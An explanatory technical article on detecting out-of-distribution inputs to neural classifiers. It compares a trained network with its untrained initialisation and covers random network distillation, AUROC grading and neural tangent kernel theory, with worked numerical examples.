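# Out-of-distribution detection by comparing a trained network with its untrained initialisation

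## Out-of-distribution detection and what an untrained network is

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data, so that the model can decline to answer or pass the case to a person. Most methods use only the trained model. A smaller group compares a trained neural network with an untrained one that has random weights, and uses the difference to estimate how similar an input is to the training data.

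CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs, with 50,000 training images of ten types: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. When a network trained to sort these photographs is shown an apple, its last layer still produces ten numbers, called logits, one for each type. The softmax function converts them into ten probabilities that sum to one. There is no option for "none of these", so if the frog logit is well above the rest, the network confidently labels the apple a frog. Training does nothing to prevent this, because the loss function compares outputs with labels only on photographs of the ten types, and so nothing pushes the apple's probabilities towards an even spread.

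Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the problem to the closed-world assumption that test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Their examples are a food classifier that receives selfies and a self-driving system that should hand control back to the driver when it encounters a scene that was not in its training data.

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it is drawn from the distribution that supplied the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for image classifiers, uses a stricter definition, which requires the ID distribution to put arbitrarily little probability wherever the OOD distribution puts substantial probability. By this definition, a photograph of a car is OOD for a dataset of animals.

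A detector has to learn the boundary between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from ID examples alone. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that no algorithm can do this in general, even when the two distributions never overlap, because any finite sample of ID data is consistent with too many candidate boundaries. Detection becomes learnable with an added assumption, such as a minimum distance between ID and OOD inputs. Every working detector therefore relies on an assumption about how OOD inputs differ from ID inputs, including one that compares a trained network with its untrained initialisation.

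### Scores, thresholds and how to grade a detector

Most detectors have two parts, a novelty score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$. The score should be higher for less familiar inputs, and the detector flags $x$ as OOD if $S(x) \ge \lambda$. Lowering the threshold catches more OOD inputs but also raises more false alarms on ID ones, so accuracy depends heavily on the choice of threshold.

The usual way to avoid this problem is to report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. As Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, the area is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random ID input. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives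 100%.

Suppose three ID photographs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three OOD photographs score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The OOD photograph at 0.9 scores higher than all three ID photographs, and those at 0.4 and 0.5 each score higher than two. The OOD photograph therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible OOD–ID pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 78%.

A second common measure is the false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95), but authors disagree about which class is "positive". Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their figure is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat ID inputs as positive, so their figure is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only three photographs of each kind, 95%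 means all three. Under the first convention, the threshold must come down to 0.4, which also flags the ID photograph at 0.6 and gives a false positive rate of 33%. Under the second, it must go above 0.6, which accepts the OOD photographs at 0.4 and 0.5 and gives a rate of 67%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

AUROC does not account for how rare OOD inputs are in practice. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector that catches 95% of OOD inputs and flags 5% of ID inputs has a high AUROC but raises about fifty false alarms for each OOD input it catches.

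### Confidence as a novelty score

The obvious place to look for a novelty score is the classifier's own output, and a confidence-based detector does just that. Write $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$ for the logits of a classifier with $K$ classes. Softmax gives class $k$ the probability

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}},$$

and the three standard scores are

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k(x), \qquad S_{\text{entropy}}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)\log p_k(x), \qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)}.$$

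The first is the maximum softmax probability (MSP) with its sign reversed, so that low confidence means high novelty. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline. Entropy depends on all $K$ probabilities and is greatest when they are equal. In practice the two tend to agree. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the softmax output from the uniform distribution, which equals $\log K$ minus the entropy, and got results that correlated closely with those from the maximum probability.

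Liu and colleagues introduced energy for out-of-distribution detection, and it is computed from the logits before softmax. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5. In their example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gives a maximum probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a house number from SVHN, a collection of street photographs. These probabilities are too close to be much use in telling the images apart, while the energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

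Why should softmax be so sure about a house number? Part of the answer is the exponential. With ten classes and nine equal logits, a lead of 2 for the tenth gives it a probability of 45%, a lead of 5 gives 94%, and a lead of 10 gives more than 99.9%. An even spread needs ten nearly equal logits, and an input from outside the training distribution has no particular reason to produce them. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed pure random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average maximum probability of 91%. (Digits tend to score higher still, which is why the baseline works as well as it does.)

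*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) adds a geometric reason. A ReLU passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. A straight line running outward from the origin eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate, and the rates differ from class to class, so the gap between the top logit and the others grows without limit. Confidence in one class therefore tends to 100% along almost every direction. Using energy instead does not reliably avoid the problem, because wherever the top logit keeps rising, the energy keeps falling, which makes the input look more familiar.

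Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and no photograph lies infinitely far from the data. The theorem also depends on the type of network. They prove that a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near stored training points, gives almost equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. The argument for ReLU networks applies to untrained networks too, because it requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in the outermost regions, and random weights nearly always satisfy this condition.

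### New classes, new styles, near and far

Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. Semantic shift introduces new classes of object or topic, like the apple. Covariate shift keeps the same classes but changes the style, quality or source of the inputs. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes and illustrates them with driving systems. A system with no bicycle category faces semantic shift when it encounters a bicycle, and a system that has to work at night faces covariate shift.

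Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the night drive. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because "dog" is still the right answer, so they don't want detectors to flag it. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, describe a rival aim, failure detection, under which any input the classifier gets wrong counts as OOD, and the blurry dog may or may not be one. They also point out that the same input can be either kind of shift, depending on what the classifier has learned. A cat is a new class for a classifier that has learned to separate dogs from vehicles, but that classifier may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is only an unusual animal.

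Benchmarks label OOD data "near" or "far" according to how difficult it is to detect. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of one such benchmark, defines near-OOD data as having only a semantic shift and far-OOD data as also having an obvious covariate shift. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near sets in version 1.5 are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show everyday objects, and the far sets are digits, textures and scenery. A high AUROC on a far set therefore does not establish whether the detector responded to the unfamiliar subject or only to the unfamiliar look of the images.

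For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found no clean way to sort the OOD sets by meaning, so they grouped them by how hard they were for existing detectors. Near-OOD is therefore harder than far-OOD on ImageNet partly because the groups were defined that way. The split remains in use; *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) keeps it and adds an "extreme-OOD" group.

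### The network before training

A network's initialisation is its state before the first training step. The standard method for ReLU networks comes from *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). It draws each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of connections coming into the unit, and sets the constant terms (biases) to zero. For example, a unit with 576 incoming connections gets weights with a standard deviation of about 0.059.

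The scale of the initial weights matters because its effect compounds from layer to layer. A ReLU zeroes half of a signal that is symmetric around zero, so each layer multiplies the signal's variance by $\tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,\mathrm{Var}(w)$, and setting $\mathrm{Var}(w) = 2/n$ makes that factor one. An older rule, $\mathrm{Var}(w) = 1/n$, halves the variance at every layer, which shrinks a typical signal about 33,000-fold over thirty layers. When He and colleagues tried the older rule on a 30-layer network, training stalled completely, but the same network learned when they used $2/n$.

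Once an untrained network's random weights are drawn, they stay fixed, so the same input always produces the same logits and the same intermediate values, or features, at each layer. The function the network computes is also usually smooth. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many small networks, evaluated each on a grid of inputs and measured how rapidly the output varied. Virtually all the ReLU networks gave smooth functions, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. Networks built with tanh, an S-shaped alternative to the ReLU, became far more irregular as their depth or weight size increased.

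An untrained ReLU network already treats similar inputs similarly, but its measure of similarity is crude. *Demystifying Randomly Initialized Networks for Evaluating Generative Models* (2022) reports that random features respond more to colour and brightness, while trained features respond more to the object's class.

An untrained classifier often favours some classes over others, rather than giving each of ten classes a probability of about 10%. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, passed photographs of cats and dogs through small untrained networks. Networks with tanh units and average pooling (which replaces neighbouring values with their mean) usually split the photographs about evenly between the two labels, while those with ReLUs and max pooling (which keeps only the largest value) usually gave every photograph the same label, which depended on the random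 initial weights. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, found an extreme case in ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. Before training, it assigned almost all of the probability to a single class, averaged over CIFAR-10's validation images.

If a trained network handles an apple roughly as it did before training, it may confidently label the apple "frog" because of its random initialisation. A confidence score would miss this error, though it would catch an output spread evenly across the classes. Detecting the error requires knowing how the untrained network responded to the apple.

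Training moves the network away from that state in small steps, each adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on some training examples. If $f_0$ is the function at initialisation and $f_T$ the function after $T$ steps, then every input $x$ has its own path from $f_0(x)$ to $f_T(x)$. Pellegrino and colleagues recorded this path for CIFAR-10 images under the usual cross-entropy loss. During the first pass through the data, the uneven class probabilities converged to about 0.1 each, and the probability of the correct class rose only afterwards. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) finds that, despite their many weights, networks with different designs and random starts have predictions that evolve within the same small set of directions.

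The network's response to the apple can also change during training, because the apple passes through the same weights, but the loss contains no term for it, so any change is a side effect of learning about other things. The comparison methods build on the idea that training may change how the network treats familiar inputs while leaving its treatment of unfamiliar ones much as it was at initialisation. If so, comparing the trained network with a random one, either its own starting state or a second network that never trains on the task, should help to show whether an input is familiar.

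Some direct evidence supports this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić et al., 2023) found that training language models on text classification mainly changed how their layers process ID text and had little effect on how they process OOD text. However, the models started from pretrained rather than random weights, and on the more complex tasks the processing of OOD text changed too.

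## Two ways to compare a trained network with a random one

There are two common ways to measure the difference between a trained network and a random one, and they point in opposite directions. Displacement is the distance between a network's output on an input after training and the same network's output on that input before training. In the notation introduced above,

$$D(x) = \lVert f_T(x) - f_0(x) \rVert,$$

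where the bars mean ordinary Euclidean length. If training acts mainly on familiar inputs, $D$ should be large on them and small on unfamiliar ones, so the novelty score is $-D(x)$.

Distillation error involves a separate random network. As Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, define it, a target network $g$ gets random weights and keeps them. A predictor $u$ of the same design starts from different random weights and trains to reproduce the target's outputs on the training inputs. With $m$ outputs each, the error is

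$$E(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(u_i(x) - g_i(x)\bigr)^2.$$

Training pushes $E$ towards zero only on the training inputs, so $E$ should be small on familiar inputs and can serve as a novelty score without a change of sign. Random network distillation (RND) uses $E$ in this way.

The signs differ because displacement measures how far training has moved a network from a random function, while distillation error measures how far a network still is from one. Suppose every network has a single output. On a photograph of a frog, training moves the classifier's output from 0.3 to 6.3, a displacement of 6.0. On an apple, which is not in the training data, the output moves from 0.2 to 1.1, a displacement of 0.9. In distillation, the predictor's output on the frog starts at −0.4 and reaches the target's value of 0.8, so the error is zero. On the apple it moves from 0.5 to 0.3 while the target's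 value is −0.6, which leaves a gap of 0.9 and a squared error of 0.81. The apple's gap is 0.9 in both cases, but this is a small displacement compared with the frog's 6.0 and a large distillation gap compared with the frog's zero. Using the wrong sign turns an AUROC of 80% into 20%.

Both scores miss an unfamiliar input if training on other inputs happens to change the network's output on it as if it were familiar. Displacement also raises a false alarm on a familiar photograph if the untrained classifier already gives it roughly the right output, because training then has little to change. If the untrained predictor happens to match the target on an unfamiliar photograph, the distillation error is small and the detector misses it.

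| | Displacement | Distillation error |
|---|---|---|
| Networks compared | Trained network and its own initialisation | Trained predictor and a fixed random target |
| Familiar input | Large | Small |
| Unfamiliar input | Small | Large |
| Novelty score | $-D(x)$ | $E(x)$ |
| Weights to keep | Initial and final weights of the network | Weights of the target and the predictor |
| Extra training | None | The predictor, on the training inputs |
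| Labels | Whatever the network's own task requires | None |

Jelenić and colleagues sort detectors by what they require. Black-box methods need only inputs and outputs, white-box methods need the weights, and open-box methods need training data or control over training. Distillation error is an open-box method. Displacement needs no training data once the network is trained, but it needs the initial weights, which developers rarely publish.

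On the other hand, a developer can add distillation to a classifier whose initial weights are no longer available, or to a system that is not a neural network. But $E$ depends on the training inputs and not on the classifier, so it may show that an apple is unfamiliar, but not why this particular classifier labels it a frog.

### Where to measure displacement

The definition does not specify which output to compare. Logits are the simplest choice. They retain changes that do not affect the prediction, such as an equal increase in all ten logits of a ten-class network. However, they lose many changes in the features just before the last layer, because an image network may have 512 such features and ten logits can reflect changes along at most ten directions in that space.

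Comparing probabilities discards more information than comparing logits, because two probability vectors can be at most $\sqrt{2}$ apart and softmax flattens large differences between logits. It can also miss a familiar photograph if the untrained network already favours the correct class. Pellegrino and colleagues' untrained ResNet-50 put almost all its probability on one class, so a familiar photograph from that class could have nearly the same probabilities before and after training. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) gives some indirect evidence against using probabilities. It tracked several scores during training and found that softmax normalisation noticeably reduced a classifier's ability to separate known from unknown classes.

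Using features from an inner layer avoids the bottleneck but requires choosing a layer. Early layers respond more to low-level statistics such as texture, and deep layers more to the subject. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows how this affects a score closely related to displacement. For a network trained on dogs, the scores of dogs and of other ImageNet pictures were similar in early layers, because the pictures come from the same collection. The scores of CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN house numbers differed in every layer.

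A bad choice of layer can reverse the ranking. Jelenić and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained language model RoBERTa to classify Amazon reviews and measured how far each text's features moved. Averaged over all layers, the features of a familiar text moved further than those of an unfamiliar one 53% of the time. In the last layer this happened 34% of the time, so displacement there would have done worse than guessing.

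A less direct option is to compare how sensitive the two networks are to small changes around an input. The norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input value, summarises this sensitivity as a single number. Comparing the norms before and after training ignores the position of the output, and the comparison must record whether the norm rose or fell. Park, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Open-Set Recognition by Jacobian Norm of Representation*, show theoretically that pulling examples of the same class together lowers the norm on known classes, while pushing different classes apart raises it on unknown ones. If the norm falls from 10 to 4 on a frog and rises from 10 to 16 on an apple, it changes by 6 in both cases, and only the direction of the change distinguishes them.

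Sources disagree on whether higher sensitivity means a more or less familiar input. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution given only model weights*, argues that it means a more familiar one, because training expands the regions a model needs and compresses the rest. One reader objected that the results covered only four images. Evidence from text supports the opposite view, held by Park and colleagues. Jelenić and colleagues used the squared Jacobian norm of the last layer as a novelty score, with higher values meaning less familiar inputs, and AUROC was between 62% and 99% across sixteen combinations of model and dataset.

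### Doing without the initial weights

No published work appears to benchmark the distance a network's outputs move from their random start, used alone, as an OOD detector. The closest is a method by Huang and colleagues, which never loads the initial weights. They observed that before training, the features of all images tend to cluster around one point. During training, the features of familiar images quickly move away from that point, while those of unfamiliar images mostly stay near it. If every image's features start at about the same point $F^*$, then the distance from $F^*$ to an image's trained features is approximately how far they moved during training.

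To estimate $F^*$, they pass images of random noise through the trained network and average the features. This assumes that the untrained network gives all inputs similar features and that training hardly changes the features of noise images. The first assumption fits Francazi and colleagues' untrained ReLU networks, whose guesses favour one class, better than their untrained tanh networks, which split their guesses evenly between classes.

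The resulting detector had an AUROC of 99.5% at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN, compared with 89.9% for maximum softmax probability. For a face-recognition network trained on web photographs of celebrities and tested on lower-quality video frames, the figures were 86.7% and 60.0%. But Huang and colleagues combined the scores of all layers and tuned the combination on 1,000 images from each familiar and each unfamiliar set, so the detector was tuned using examples of the unfamiliar data it had to detect.

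These results also don't isolate the effect of displacement, because the detector runs only the trained network. Familiar images might lie far from $F^*$ because trained networks give them longer feature vectors, and *Open-Set Recognition* found that feature vector length alone performs very well. A direct test would also compute $f_0(x)$ and check whether subtracting it improves detection.

Could a freshly drawn random network $f_0'$ stand in for the lost one? It comes from the same distribution of weights, but it is a different function:

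$$f_T(x) - f_0'(x) = \bigl(f_T(x) - f_0(x)\bigr) + \bigl(f_0(x) - f_0'(x)\bigr).$$

The first bracket is the displacement, and the second is noise that remains even on familiar inputs. In the earlier example, the apple's output moved from 0.2 to 1.1, a difference of 0.9. If we compared the trained network with a fresh network that outputs −1.4, the difference would be 2.5, and with one that outputs 1.0, it would be 0.1. The noise distorts the comparison most on unfamiliar inputs, where the true displacement is small.

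In the theory of very wide networks, both Zanger and colleagues and *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023) write the trained network as its initial function $f_0$ plus a correction learnt from the data. So only subtracting $f_0$, rather than another random function, leaves exactly the correction.

Averaging over many fresh networks doesn't recover the displacement either. The random weights of the last layer have mean zero, so the logits of a fresh network average to zero on any input, and the mean squared distance works out as

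$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_T(x) - f_0'(x) \rVert^2 = \lVert f_T(x) \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_0'(x) \rVert^2 .$$

The last term does not depend on the training data, and the rest is the size of the trained logits, so the comparison has become a confidence-based detector with an added term. It might still work, but not because of how training changed $f_0$ into $f_T$. The substitution makes even less sense for inner features, because feature 17 of one random network has no particular relation to feature 17 of another.

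A better remedy is to regenerate the true initial weights from the random seed. A random number generator produces the same sequence from the same seed, but the weights match only if the code draws them in the same order. Adding a layer, or updating a library in a way that changes how a layer draws its weights, can alter all the weights drawn afterwards.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which proposes a way for developers to prove they carried out a training run, includes a statistical test of whether claimed starting weights follow the right distribution. The test is sensitive enough that, on average, it rejected a ResNet-20 after seven training steps and a ResNet-50 after one. However, a wrong draw from the right distribution passes as easily as the right one. Correlating the candidate starting weights with the trained weights is more informative. Unless training has erased all trace of the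 starting weights, the right draw will correlate with the trained weights, whereas a wrong draw of a million weights should give a correlation within a few thousandths of zero.

If the seed is also lost, retraining does not recover the original initial weights. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two runs of the same procedure from different random weights end at different and equally valid parameters. Retraining therefore gives the developer a new classifier whose displacement can be measured, but the old classifier's displacement still cannot be.

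The initial state also includes running averages if the network uses batch normalisation, as many image networks do. Batch normalisation rescales features by their mean and spread, which it computes from the current batch during training and takes from running averages at test time. Before the first training step, the running averages still have their default values, so an untrained network in test mode computes a different function from the one that the first step adjusts. Displacement from the test-mode function includes a rescaling that affects familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. *PISCES* (2026), which looks for anomalies in solar-wind measurements, ran four untrained controls with default averages and two with averages estimated from training data. A study of displacement would need to state which kind of untrained network it used.

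### Comparing two trained networks

Some methods resemble displacement but compare two trained networks. A blog post, *Self KL-divergence for detecting out of distribution data and unsupervised text classification*, starts from the same premise, that training shifts a network's output on the data and leaves it random elsewhere. It trains two digit classifiers from different random weights and flags an input when their output probabilities diverge by more than ten times the usual amount. The author could almost always construct a nonsense image that a single classifier labelled confidently, but only occasionally one that the pair failed to flag.

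This is ensemble disagreement and, like distillation error, it is larger on unfamiliar inputs. On a familiar digit, both classifiers converge on the same label, so their difference is small. On an unfamiliar input, each classifier's output stays near its initial value, so the difference is roughly $f_0(x) - f_0'(x)$. This initial difference is the signal when both networks have been trained, although it is noise when only one has.

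When two networks start from the same weights, their disagreement after training still measures how they differ from each other, not how far either has moved from its initialisation. *Single Model Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Data Centering* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and Anirudh, 2022) trains networks from the same initial weights, each on a copy of the data shifted by a different constant. The trained networks still disagreed slightly, and larger disagreement indicated greater uncertainty. The notation $\theta_0$ can also mislead. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses it in describing a likelihood-ratio method, for the parameters of a reference model trained on noisy copies of the data, not for an initialisation.

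Two checkpoints of a single run are a harder case, because the first checkpoint is $f_0$ itself. As the reference moves later, the meaning of a large change can reverse. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, save checkpoints throughout training and compare the label at each with the final label. They reject inputs whose label still disagrees late in training, so a large late change counts against an input. This is consistent with displacement, because a familiar photograph can move a long way early in training and then settle, giving it a large total displacement but a small late one.

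The method is meant to reject likely mistakes, whether or not the input is OOD. On CIFAR-10, with the error rate on accepted images held to 2%, it accepted 91.2% of test images, compared with 85.8% for a threshold on the maximum softmax probability. However, a predicted label that changes late in training does not necessarily mean the input is unfamiliar. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives a synthetic example in which the unstable points lie where the classes overlap, so even the correct label is ambiguous.

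The choice of checkpoint can greatly affect the results. *JaRS* (2026) tested comparisons between a finished image generator and its earlier checkpoints as a way to find images that the generator had memorised. For one comparison, AUROC rose from 84% with a reference from step 5,000 to 94% with one from step 150,000, while another did best with a reference from step 50,000. Memorisation is a different problem from OOD detection, but the checkpoint needs to be chosen with the same care for both. An early checkpoint is not equivalent to the initialisation, because it may already separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that partly trained generative models can detect OOD inputs as well as fully trained ones, or better.

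## Why training should change familiar inputs more than unfamiliar ones

The main argument that training changes a network's output more on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones comes from the theory of very wide networks. In that theory, a short formula gives the change in output for any input. The formula also shows when the argument fails, and some of these failures are likely in real networks.

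### The neural tangent kernel

A network uses the same weights for every input, so a training step on a photograph of a frog also changes its output on an apple. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures the size of this side effect. For a network with a single output $f$ and a list $\theta$ of weights and biases, it is

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x') = \sum_j \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_j}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

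Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes with one weight. The kernel is large if the outputs on $x$ and $x'$ depend on the same weights in the same direction, and zero if they depend on different weights.

For example, the straight line $f(x) = a + bx$ has derivatives 1 with respect to $a$ and $x$ with respect to $b$, so $K(x,x') = 1 + xx'$. Suppose the output at $x' = 1$ is 0.8 too low and the learning rate is 0.1. A training step then adds 0.08 to both $a$ and $b$, which raises the output by 0.16 at $x=1$ and 0.32 at $x=3$, and leaves it unchanged at $x=-1$. These changes are 0.08 times the kernel values, which are 2, 4 and 0 respectively.

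A neural network's derivatives depend on its current weights, so the kernel normally changes as the network learns. According to Zanger and colleagues, as the width (the number of units in each layer) goes to infinity, the kernel at initialisation no longer depends on which random weights were drawn, and it stays the same throughout training. Roughly, with so many weights, each needs to move only a tiny amount to fit the data, too little to change the derivatives.

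### A formula for displacement

Suppose a very wide network trains on inputs $X = (x_1,\dots,x_n)$ with targets $y$, and the loss is half the sum of squared errors. If the steps are very small, each training input changes the output on $x$ at a rate equal to the kernel times the remaining error on that training input:

$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x,x_i)\,\bigl(y_i - f_t(x_i)\bigr).$$

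Write $K(X,X)$ for the table of kernel values between training inputs and $K(x,X)$ for the row of values between $x$ and each of them. Because the kernel is constant, the errors on the training inputs decay exponentially. Adding up the resulting changes on $x$ gives the solution in Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*:

$$f_t(x) - f_0(x) = K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\bigl(I - e^{-tK(X,X)}\bigr)\bigl(y - f_0(X)\bigr).$$

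After long training the exponential term vanishes, which leaves

$$f_T(x) - f_0(x) = K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\bigl(y - f_0(X)\bigr),$$

and $D(x)$ is the size of this quantity. The last factor is how wrong the untrained network was on the training inputs. The inverse matrix stops near-duplicates in the training data from counting several times over, and $K(x,X)$ passes the corrections on to $x$ according to its similarity to each training input.

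Suppose a network has one training point, at $x=0$ with target 1, and its initial output there is 0.2. The kernel is $K(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, which falls from 1 towards 0 as two inputs move apart. The initial error is 0.8, so the displacement is $0.8\,e^{-x^2/2}$, which equals 0.80 at $x=0$, 0.49 at $x=1$ and 0.009 at $x=3$. Training fits the familiar point and barely changes the output at the distant one, as the displacement method requires.

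Zanger and colleagues put a minus sign before the correction in their version of the equation, but their formula for the average trained output implies a plus. With a minus, the network in the example would output −0.6 on its training point after training, instead of the target of 1.

*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* derives a variant for training that penalises moving the weights away from their initial values. The penalty adds a constant to the diagonal of $K(X,X)$. If the constant is 0.25, every displacement in the example shrinks by a fifth, so the ranking of inputs stays the same.

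To be useful for OOD detection, an approximation must hold beyond the training inputs. Chen, Li and Lin (2024) prove in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* that, for a given training set, a sufficiently wide ReLU network stays close to the kernel solution on every input in a bounded region throughout training. The formula therefore covers unfamiliar inputs within that region, and whether displacement detects them depends on the kernel and the initial errors.

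### When familiar inputs barely move

On a training input, the formula simplifies to the initial error, $D(x_i) = |y_i - f_0(x_i)|$, for any kernel. If the untrained network in the example had output exactly 1 at $x=0$, the displacement would be zero everywhere, so the score could not be used to distinguish the training point from any other input.

A network with one output may start close to its target on a familiar input, in which case training barely changes that output. If initial outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 5% of networks start within 0.1 of a target of 1. The risk is much smaller with ten outputs. Zanger and colleagues show that the outputs of an infinitely wide network are statistically independent even though they share hidden layers, so the chance that all ten start within 0.1 of their targets is less than one in a billion. It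 is more common for only some outputs to start near their targets, which makes some familiar inputs look less familiar than others by chance.

Corrections can also cancel between training points. With the same kernel, if training points at −1 and 1 have initial errors of +0.8 and −0.8, the two corrections cancel at $x=0$ and the displacement there is zero. At $x=-2$, outside the range of the data, the displacement is 0.55. Both inputs are one unit from the nearest training point, but $x=0$ is scored as completely novel and $x=-2$ as fairly familiar. Exact cancellation is again less likely with several outputs, because the corrections would have to cancel in all of them.

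Chen and colleagues explain that some theorists avoid random initial outputs by building the network as the difference between two copies with the same initial weights, so that $f_0(x)=0$ for every input. Displacement is then the size of the trained output, so comparing the network with its initialisation adds nothing to a detector that uses the trained outputs directly. In an ordinary network, the comparison can add information only to the extent that $f_0(x)$ varies from input to input and is not tiny compared with the trained output.

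### When unfamiliar inputs move too

The kernel in the example falls almost to zero at a distance, but the kernels of actual networks need not. Chaudhari and Moura study a ReLU network with one hidden layer in which only the biases learn. Its kernel is proportional to the number of hidden units that are active on both inputs. In the wide limit, the kernel depends only on the angle $\phi$ between the inputs (after adding one constant entry to each). Relative to its value for identical inputs, it equals $1 - \phi/\pi$, which is one half at a right angle. Photographs have no negative pixel values, so no two can be more than a right angle apart unless preprocessing subtracts the average. Training on a single photograph would therefore change the network's output on every other photograph by at least half as much as on the training photograph.

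Larger training sets reduce the problem. For example, suppose a network has ten outputs, all starting at zero, and trains on ten photographs from each of ten classes, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The kernel is 1 between a photograph and itself, 0.9 between photographs of the same class and 0.5 between photographs of different classes. A new frog has a kernel value of 0.9 with the training frogs and 0.5 with the other training photographs, while an apple has 0.5 with all of them. By the formula, training moves the new frog's "frog" output to 0.98 and barely changes its other outputs, for a displacement of 0.98. It moves each of the apple's outputs to about 0.09, for a displacement of 0.29.

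So training changes the apple by roughly the average of all the corrections, but it moves the frog more than three times as far. This gap takes time to appear. The network learns the shift that all photographs share about thirteen times faster than the differences between classes, because the shared shift corresponds to an eigenvalue of $K(X,X)$ of 54.1 and the class differences to one of 4.1. At time $t=0.05$, the frog has moved 0.34 and the apple 0.27. This fits Pellegrino and colleagues' observation that CIFAR-10 networks first even out their class probabilities and only then learn the correct classes. The small early gap also suggests that displacement is a poor score for a network that has trained only briefly.

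*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports a similar pattern in real networks. As inputs move further from the training distribution, predictions often approach a constant close to the best prediction possible without using the input. In the example, that constant is 0.1 for each class, and the apple's outputs end near it.

The finding that predictions on unfamiliar inputs approach a constant is in some tension with the idea behind displacement. If training did not change the network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs, they would stay at their initial values, which can differ between inputs. If the outputs approach a constant, training must have removed those differences. Both can be true only if the untrained network already gives nearly the same output for every input, in which case $f_0(x)$ carries little information about $x$.

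The formula does not require the kernel to fall with distance. For the kernel $K(x,x') = xx'$ and one training point at $x=1$, again with an initial error of 0.8, the displacement is $0.8\,|x|$. This is 0.8 at the training point and 2.4 at $x=3$, so the input further from the data looks more familiar.

ReLU networks have this problem. If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying its input by a positive number $c$ multiplies every unit's value by $c$, before training and after it. So

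$$D(cx) = \lVert f_T(cx) - f_0(cx)\rVert = c\,D(x),$$

which holds exactly at any width and with any loss. Brightness alone can then reverse a ranking. If the frog photograph above moves by 0.98 at full brightness, the same photograph at a quarter of the brightness moves by about 0.25, less than the apple's 0.29.

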